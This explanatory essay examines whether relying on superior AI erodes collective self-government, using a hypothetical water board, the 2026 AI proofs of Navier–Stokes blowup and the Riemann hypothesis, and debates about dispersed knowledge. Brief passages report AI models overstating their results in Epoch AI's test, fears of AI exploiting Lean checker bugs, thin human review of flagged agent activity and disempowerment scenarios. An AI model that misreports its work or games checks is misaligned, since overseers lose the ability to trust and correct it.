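# Does reliance on superior AI erode human self-government and confidence in it?

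## What is collective self-government, and what would it mean for AI to erode it?

Collective self-government is the practice by which a people makes, contests and revises decisions that bind everyone in the group, including those who argued against them. Such decisions include a tax, a speed limit or a ban on watering lawns in August. Democracy is the best-known form of collective self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines it as collective decision-making in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage, such as one vote each. This definition covers clubs and firms as well as states. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform the best human experts at a growing number of tasks, and people who make public decisions have begun to rely on the results. A people that relies on AI in this way might keep its elections and parliament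 but still govern itself less than before.

Whether that would be a loss in itself depends on why self-government matters, and philosophers disagree. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl understand self-government as joint authorship. Citizens are joint authors of their laws when the laws express intentions they hold together, much as a person is the author of a career they chose. The citizens' choices must help bring the laws about, so a government that correctly guessed everyone's wishes and enacted them unasked would leave its people without self-government. Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, whom Lovett and Zuehl mainly argue against, trace the intrinsic value of democracy to equality alone, because democracy spares people from living as one another's inferiors. On that view, a machine that ruled over everyone alike would take away much less of value than it would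 on Lovett and Zuehl's view. Lovett and Zuehl also allow that a people can achieve authorship to a greater or lesser degree, so self-government can erode as well as end.

Human sovereignty, a broader idea than self-government, means that human beings hold the final say over the decisions that shape their common future. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. A day earlier, OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* had listed "humanity's control over its own future" among the things that AI developers must preserve. People can lose self-government while human sovereignty remains, as they do under a human dictator. A town might also surrender its own affairs to a machine that a parliament elsewhere could still switch off.

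A superior AI is a system that clearly outperforms the best people at a given task. Chess programs have been superior in this sense for decades, but their skill at chess is no reason to let them govern. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, presumably including governing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the size of the gap in ability matters more than its existence. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators with a few staff economists can see whether inflation hit the target, question the bankers in public and replace them. Rost calls such a gap "bounded". It becomes "radical" when the overseers can no longer evaluate the expert well enough for the usual checks to work. Self-governing peoples have long deferred to people who know more, and have built up a body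 of law for doing so. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for guidance on AI because that law already deals with agencies that are more expert than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their original goals.

### From advice to handover

At the low end of the scale, an AI gives advice. Someone asks a question, weighs the answer against what else they know, and decides. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that people leave this stage when they use the AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking and little thought of alternatives. Courts have tried to keep such tools advisory. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided that it informed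 the sentence but did not determine it. Rost thinks this limit is sustainable there because a judge can still form an independent view. But COMPAS was hardly superior AI, since later research found it no better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. Whether judges could maintain the same limit with a far more capable system is an open question.

Further along, people adopt the machine's proposals by default. The rules still require a human signature, but the signer rarely changes anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. It argues that a system that draws up the options can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off.

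In delegation, one party openly gives another the power to decide, but keeps the power to check its decisions and to take that power back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in delegation, and treats agents that choose their own goals and pursue them without asking permission as its most extreme form. Handover goes further than delegation by giving AI lasting authority over major public decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes the fullest version, in which humanity gives a godlike AI control of its future and lives on in comfort under its direction. Some writers use "handoff" to mean handover or a narrower version of it.

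*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for organisations that make high-stakes decisions, turns the scale into a formula:

$$u^{\text{exec}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $u^{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI recommends, $u^{\text{ref}}$ is what an independent, already validated method recommends, $u^{\text{exec}}$ is what the organisation does, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI advises releasing 40 million litres a day from a reservoir and the engineers advise 30 million. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the organisation releases 32.5 million. It ignores the AI if $\alpha$ is 0 and does whatever the AI recommends if $\alpha$ is 1.

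Many public decisions, such as whether to build a dam, can't be averaged like this. The formula is still helpful, partly because it leaves out the difference between delegating a decision completely and giving it up. In both cases $\alpha = 1$, but townspeople who have only delegated the decision can still lower $\alpha$.

### When reliance becomes dependence

Reliance is using an AI's output to decide or act while still being able to do without it. Dependence is reliance that has become too expensive or disruptive to end. The obstacles to ending it are mostly mundane. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) writes that a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the systems that check identities and monitor operations, and retrain staff. A state can have full legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical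 way to change the supplier without interrupting the service.

Tran asks whether any such commitment leaves an alternative that is technically, contractually and organisationally feasible ("retained option value"), and whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to correct it ("authoritative corrigibility"). A government could easily have one without the other. For example, it might have a rival supplier available but no office responsible for noticing that the current one is failing. Tran's paper, a conceptual review of 72 references, reports that the published indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank largely don't measure whether exit is feasible. So there are no good figures on how dependent governments have become.

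Dependence is not a disaster in itself; every town depends on an electricity grid. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an essay on rulers who see the world only through what their administrators prepare for them, argues that dependence is rational and necessary in a complex society because no one person can know everything that ruling requires. It argues that the ruler need only be able to audit the chain of evidence. Dependence can also arise anywhere on the scale. A ministry that has closed its forecasting office depends on the AI's forecasts even if ministers make every decision themselves.

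### Authority, ability and confidence

People who worry about AI and self-government often have different losses in mind. One is the loss of authority, the right and power to decide. Another is the loss of ability, the skill to decide and to judge others' decisions. A third is the loss of confidence, the belief that people can and should decide.

Philosophers distinguish a state's de facto authority from its right to command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority, a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and most people obey its rules because many of them think it has that right. Lovett and Zuehl have a thought experiment in which a people loses authority and nothing else. A reliable deity supplies an algorithm that takes current social conditions as input and outputs perfectly just laws, and the people replace their legislature with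 it. The citizens may be as well informed as ever, and as sure that they could manage by themselves, but they no longer decide what the laws are. Some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl reply that it is a high-tech version of an old complaint that rigid constitutions let the dead govern the living.

Institutions and citizens can keep the authority to govern while losing the ability to use it well. Tran mentions regulators with strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Lovett and Zuehl similarly argue that if most citizens know very little about politics and bend the evidence to suit their party, they get much less of the good of self-government, even though they keep the vote and even if they are all equally ignorant. Such voters may still feel sure of themselves. Judging a result also takes less skill than producing it, and people can keep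 the ability to judge for longer. For example, a patient who could never perform an operation can usually tell that it has failed.

People can lose confidence in self-government before they lose self-government itself. Teslo reports a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big laboratories who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of a machine. This person did not prefer that outcome, but said "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". The speaker presumably has more technical skill than almost anyone, and belongs to a generation that, as Teslo observes, still has some authority over how the technology develops. A single anonymous remark shows that confidence can be lost separately, but not how often this happens. Confidence also has two parts. One is what political scientists call political efficacy, a person's belief that people like them can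 understand and influence politics. The other is the belief that people should govern themselves, which someone with high political efficacy might still give up if they concluded that a machine would do better.

A people can lose authority, ability or confidence without losing the other two, but this may not be the usual case. John Stuart Mill and Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that people who share in ruling learn to stand up for themselves, and Mill's successors add that sharing in ruling makes people more active and gives them a reason to think carefully. If so, a people that gives up authority will in time lose ability and confidence too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that such arguments are only as good as the causal theories behind them.

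### The water board

In a hypothetical town of 40,000 people, a water board of seven elected members employs four engineers. The board decides how much water to draw from the reservoir, which mains to replace and whose water use to restrict in a drought.

In the first year, the board buys an AI system that forecasts demand better than the engineers do. Every week the engineers compare its forecasts with their own. The board members argue about what to do in a dry spring, and they vote. The town has lost nothing so far. If anything, the board is more confident because it knows more.

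By the third year the system drafts whole operating plans, and the board changes its rules so that a plan takes effect unless four members object within ten days. At first they object often. The engineers look into each objection and nearly always find that the system's plan was better, so the objections dwindle and then stop. The board has now lost the real authority that comes with framing the options, but it keeps its formal authority, since a single vote would restore the old rule. Ability is also intact, though the engineers get less practice. The members' confidence has started to decline, because they stopped objecting after coming to believe that their objections were worthless. If they had stopped because they were busy, they might think no less of their own judgement.

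In the sixth year money is short, and the board dismisses the engineers, who by then only agree with the machine. The town loses the ability to draw up a plan and to tell a good one from a bad one. In the formula, $u^{\text{ref}}$ has disappeared and $\alpha$ is 1 in practice, regardless of the by-laws. Reliance now gradually turns into dependence. For a year or two the board could hire the engineers back. After that, they have retired or found other jobs, the only current map of the pipes is in the system's own format, and leaving the system costs more than the town can pay.

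In the ninth year a plan cuts the water pressure in the eastern district for six weeks. When residents ask why, the system produces an explanation that nobody on the board can assess, and no other supplier will take on a network it cannot map. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, counts people as being in control only if they can notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and only if they would face consequences for failing to act. The board members do have something to lose, as there is an election in the spring. But they cannot tell whether the cut is a mistake, they can contest it only by complaining, and they cannot halt the system without stopping the pumps. They still have the formal right to decide, but they have lost the power and the ability to do so. They may still be quite certain that the town ought to decide about its own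 water, but just as certain that it can't.

All of this could have happened without any fault in the machine. The cut may well have been the right decision, and the town has probably had cheaper and better water for nine years. No one ever voted to hand over control, but the board fits McKee's claim that organisations give it away one delegation at a time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for the worst case, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People must have permanently lost the means of revising the arrangements under which AI operates. Dependence does not meet this test, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control. The town is still some way from meeting it, because it can borrow engineers from the next town, though only while the next town still employs some.

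### Why the question is practical in 2026

AI systems have begun to solve mathematical problems that defeated people for decades, which makes it harder to assume that the most difficult judgements will stay with humans. People now publicly dispute whether to let such systems direct society. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Being Against Handoverism* that anyone who lets an AI write software has already handed it some decisions. AI companies have gone furthest. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) track how these companies are passing AI research to their own AI agents, and distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. At Anthropic, the company's own Claude models write more than 90% of the code that goes into use. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research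 and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all the records. These are private firms deciding about their own research, so no electorate has lost a vote. In the water board's terms, they are somewhere around the third year. They have delegated decision-making least, and people still set the broad direction of research and approve the release of new models.

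## When does AI succeed on problems that people have long failed to solve?

The hypothetical town's board came to trust its AI because of the system's forecasts, and the next week's meter readings showed how good each one had been. AI's most famous successes have also come on problems where people could not find the answer but could recognise it once they had it.

Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, set out fuller conditions in a Nobel Prize lecture. A problem suits AI if it has a massive space of combinations to search, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The board game Go meets these conditions. It has about $10^{170}$ possible positions, more than the number of atoms in the universe, but the rules determine the winner, and a computer can simulate a game by playing it. DeepMind's AlphaGo played against itself and learned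 which few moves were worth examining. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

Mathematics has a vast space to search, since a proof is a chain of steps with many possible continuations at each point. It also has data, in published mathematics. The measure of success varies by problem. Some problems come with a score, such as how many equal spheres can touch another one, and a program can improve its score bit by bit. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have found any one of the results within months.

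Most famous conjectures have no score that shows how close an attempted proof is to succeeding. A proof with one bad step may be nearly finished or worthless, and it can be hard to know which. These conjectures therefore looked like poor candidates for AI until 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each.

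OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blowup and described how the company found it. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents, which could run code and message one another. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. The researchers also assigned easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

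The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. In the solution, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid spinning in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The hard part is keeping the force smooth, because several terms in the equations become enormous near the blowup and must cancel so exactly that only a gentle push remains.

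Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) across all the problems, which Willison, a software developer, calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

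People chose the problems, split them into versions, and saw how the Euler result could be used. Other people's mathematics may also have played a part. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had found forced blowups for the Euler equations and two related systems. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that their work built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before it was released. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

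OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem, of which there were six according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. The other five also ask for proofs, so Hassabis's conditions fit them about as well and can't explain why Navier–Stokes was solved first. The most likely explanation is that it had an easier related problem whose solution could help solve it. OpenAI also stopped early on the other five, so its failure to solve them is poor evidence that AI can't. Expert opinion was not much of a guide either. In June, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*, reported new results that seemed to favour a more human path to a blowup over AI methods.

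In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. This is a stronger result than blowup with a force, because the singularity must arise from the fluid's own motion. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then converts it into an exact one. Specialists had already expected that a proof might work this way. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also wrote a human-readable proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations.

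### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers thin out as they get larger. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an attempt by a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt failed, but it raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

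Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different techniques, which worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that turned out to be useful, to 16 November. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s.

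The division of labour differed from OpenAI's in September. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compares Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So an expert's help is not always necessary, but it may still matter for the hardest problems. One case cannot settle that, since nobody knows how long Claude would have taken without Alpöge.

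This proof was too long for people to check by reading. It ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and Alpöge released it only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) guesses that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Checking it took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains the process.

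A formal proof can have no errors in its steps and still prove the wrong statement. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted the wording. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Several programs, written by different programmers in different languages, then checked the file, which contained nothing that could run and interfere with them.

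The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people then found a number of them in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every step. Some users feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a new checker, `con-leche`, which was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

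Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but don't yet really know why. Tao ranked November's three big results by how well people had "digested" them, with the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last because it exists only in Lean. Digesting a proof matters because mathematicians often want it for its ideas. Tao (2026) had made this point about Navier–Stokes a few days before OpenAI solved it. Engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do, so the answer would make little practical difference to them. The problem was valuable mainly as a source of new mathematics, and Tao feared that a solution generated mostly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

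Companies can try many problems and announce only the ones they solve, so successes like these may give a flattering picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, so nobody chose it afterwards for being easy for machines. That is a good reply for mathematics. Yudkowsky also expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as a definite test.

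### The arithmetic of checking

When an AI produces many answers and most of them are wrong, the value of the whole exercise depends on the checker. Suppose that a share $p$ of the proposed answers are right, that the checker passes a share $s$ of the right answers, and that it also passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

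When right answers are rare, a checker that rejects 99% of wrong answers can still accept more wrong answers than right ones. If an AI proposes 100,000 answers and 1 in 1,000 is right, a checker that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right. If the checker passes no wrong answers, every accepted answer will be right, however bad the AI's average attempt is.

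| Share of proposed answers that are right | Share of wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |
| Any share above zero | None | 100% |

Generating more answers does not make up for a checker that passes some wrong ones, because ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many right answers and ten times as many wrong ones that get through. A second checker can help a great deal. If it also passes 1% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, only 0.01% get past both (second row of the table). If both checkers make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. This is why it matters that different people wrote the programs that checked the Riemann proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls Lean a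 far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Two language models trained on much the same text may well accept the same bad argument.

The formula also treats $f$ as fixed, which is too optimistic if the AI keeps trying until something passes. Wrong answers that pass the checker may be much easier to find than right ones, in which case a long enough search will find the wrong ones first. This is why bugs in Lean were a worry.

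A better AI raises $p$, and with it the share of accepted answers that are right. If 9 in 10 proposals are right, even the 1% checker accepts only about 1 wrong answer in every 900 it accepts. But before people stop checking, they need some reason to believe that $p$ is 9 in 10, and the most obvious way to find out is to check a good sample of the answers.

Rejecting an answer is often easier than accepting one. A single bad step is enough to invalidate a proof as it stands, whereas accepting it means checking every page. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models had found problems in it within hours. Shorter arguments need less checking. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem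 in algebra, and posted the result on social media. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several independent mathematicians have since verified it.

### When the check is an experiment

Outside mathematics, checking an answer usually requires an experiment, which costs money and takes time. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary by the news site UA.News of a report in *Nature*. That rate is high enough to be useful because a laboratory can test a hundred designs and keep the eleven or so that bind. But binding is only the first requirement for a drug. Testing whether the protein is safe and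 helps patients takes much longer, and nobody can do it for hundreds of candidates.

If AI makes ideas easier to produce but no easier to test, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found some sign of this among 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against 25% who said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. Still, the pattern fits the study's conclusion that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research as the earlier ones get easier.

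### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good place to test Yudkowsky's prediction because some of its problems have a numerical human record to compare against. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 53.6%. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled ones already in the literature.

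Epoch AI, a research group, posed a harder version of the challenge in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

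The same model, Fable 5, closed most of the gap in one contest and almost none of it in the other, although both had a clear measure of success. The most likely reason is that the first contest rewarded skilful use of known ideas, while the second called for a new one. The check was also much weaker than Lean, because a training run takes time and money and gives a noisy result, and a model that misreads the noise can spend days on a dead end. "Definitely test" seems to require a result that is fast and cheap as well as clear.

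Other research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and both of their papers were "unambiguously rejected". Two papers is a tiny sample, and graders who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach, though the wording suggests that the decisions weren't close.

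Some of the difference between these failures and the successes in mathematics may also come from the strength of the models and the money behind them, rather than the kind of problem. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents, millions of dollars and a model well beyond any it had released. Kirgis and colleagues worked in July with much smaller budgets.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

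In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can establish whether the answer is right, and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Most public decisions are closer to the open-ended kind, if only because people disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

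The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but the line isn't neat. Models did badly on Epoch AI's task even though it was verifiable. People can also sometimes make an open-ended task verifiable by building a checker for it. The Riemann proof could be certified in a day only because volunteers had spent years writing Mathlib.

The claim would be in doubt if someone repeated the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on a few dozen papers with the strongest models, and the original authors accepted a good share of the results. A gap that narrowed with each new generation of models would also count against the claim, even if the authors still rejected most of the papers. AI solving more prize problems would not, since the claim predicts that.

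Mathematics may provide another test fairly soon. Turning 17 million lines of Lean into an argument that number theorists can follow and teach is an open-ended task, because no program can certify that an explanation is illuminating. Alpöge expects the proof to become massively simpler, probably immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, thinks extracting the ideas will take years. If AI does most of this work quickly, the chasm is narrower than Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe.

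## Can AI solve political problems in the same way?

Mathematicians spent more than 160 years disagreeing about how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they always agreed on what a proof would have to show. People who want to fix a housing shortage often disagree about what a solution should achieve. Some want lower rents, some want to own a home, and others mainly want their street to stay as it is.

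Political problems go unsolved for at least three reasons. A government may not know which of a dozen training schemes gets people out of poverty. Citizens may know what each option would do and still want different things. Or everyone may agree on a plan and fail to carry it out. This often happens in climate policy, because each country does best if the others cut their emissions and it doesn't. Most problems involve some of each. Greater intelligence would clearly help with ignorance, but it is much less clear that it would help with conflicting aims or broken promises.

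### Wicked problems

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber divided problems into "tame" and "wicked" ones in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They wanted to explain why expert planners did so badly on problems such as crime and poverty. Their examples of tame problems included solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves. In both cases the solver knows what the task is and can tell when it is done.

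People dispute how to state a wicked problem because each way of stating it points to a remedy. If poverty is a lack of money, the government should send money. If it is a lack of skills, the government should open colleges, and if the region has no jobs, neither may help much. Planners can't settle this by gathering all the facts first, since they need some idea of the problem to know which facts to gather. Rittel and Webber concluded that policies in a pluralistic society cannot be "meaningfully correct or false", because there is no undisputed public good to measure them against.

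Trying out a solution to a wicked problem also has consequences. A city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood to see whether it eases traffic cannot restore the neighbourhood afterwards. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could fail at Navier–Stokes any number of times, and the company lost only what it spent on computing. A government gets a few attempts, other people have to live with each one, and the results may take twenty years to appear. An AI could try thousands of policies in a simulated society, but the simulation would have to be right about how people react to a policy that nobody has tried, and the main way to check that is to try the policy.

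Some of this goes too far. Smallpox was a social problem for centuries, and vaccination ended it without anyone first settling what the public good is. Wicked problems also have tame parts. Whether rent subsidies mostly end up with landlords is a question of fact. Economists can study it by comparing cities, and a government can test a subsidy in one district before extending it to the whole country. Such studies can't determine how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. AI could help a great deal with the questions of fact, and people who have been arguing about those might then find that they have less to argue about, or that they had disagreed for other reasons all along.

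### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Even planners who agree on their aims may lack the knowledge to achieve them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in a dispute about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of things like factories and machines, there would be no real prices for comparing ways of producing goods. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short.

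Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no central board could have the information it needed. A panel of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each have a little of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. Statistics omit it because their compilers have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

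Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, and thought an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the price. Faster computers don't really answer Hayek's objection that nobody could supply the numbers the equations needed.

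Modern AI might be able to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn know-how that people could never write down into data that others can copy, by learning from sensors, transcripts and recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more information at once than any human head office. Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, who might run the branches of a café chain. If only the managers can have the local knowledge, the chain does best when each manager also owns the café, because owners have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Once AI can pass that knowledge to headquarters, central ownership is sure to do better whenever

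$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters coordinates the cafés, $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated yield that the manager could get without headquarters, and $K$ is the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 of 50 cafés and $\alpha$ is 0.5, coordination has to make effort 7.6 times as productive before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 50, about 1.5 times is enough.

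Companies began to centralise in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

AI can also move knowledge outwards from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters holds much of its know-how about marketing and supply, so a café owner with a good AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. Applying the model to politics is harder still to justify, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig judge each form of ownership by the total value it produces, and a country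 has no such agreed measure.

The Cosmos Institute's deeper objection is that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Sony's market research kept finding no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one. The example is imperfect because Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and a machine might have noticed that too. Still, someone had to make and sell the Walkman to find out whether people wanted it. To test this objection in a simulation, researchers would need an artificial economy with something to discover. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which compares forms of planning by computer, acknowledges that its experiment does not yet include a common discovery problem.

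Hayek also has supporters in the AI industry. DBx (2026), on the blog Café Hayek, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the company Thinking Machines said central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not for lack of intelligence.

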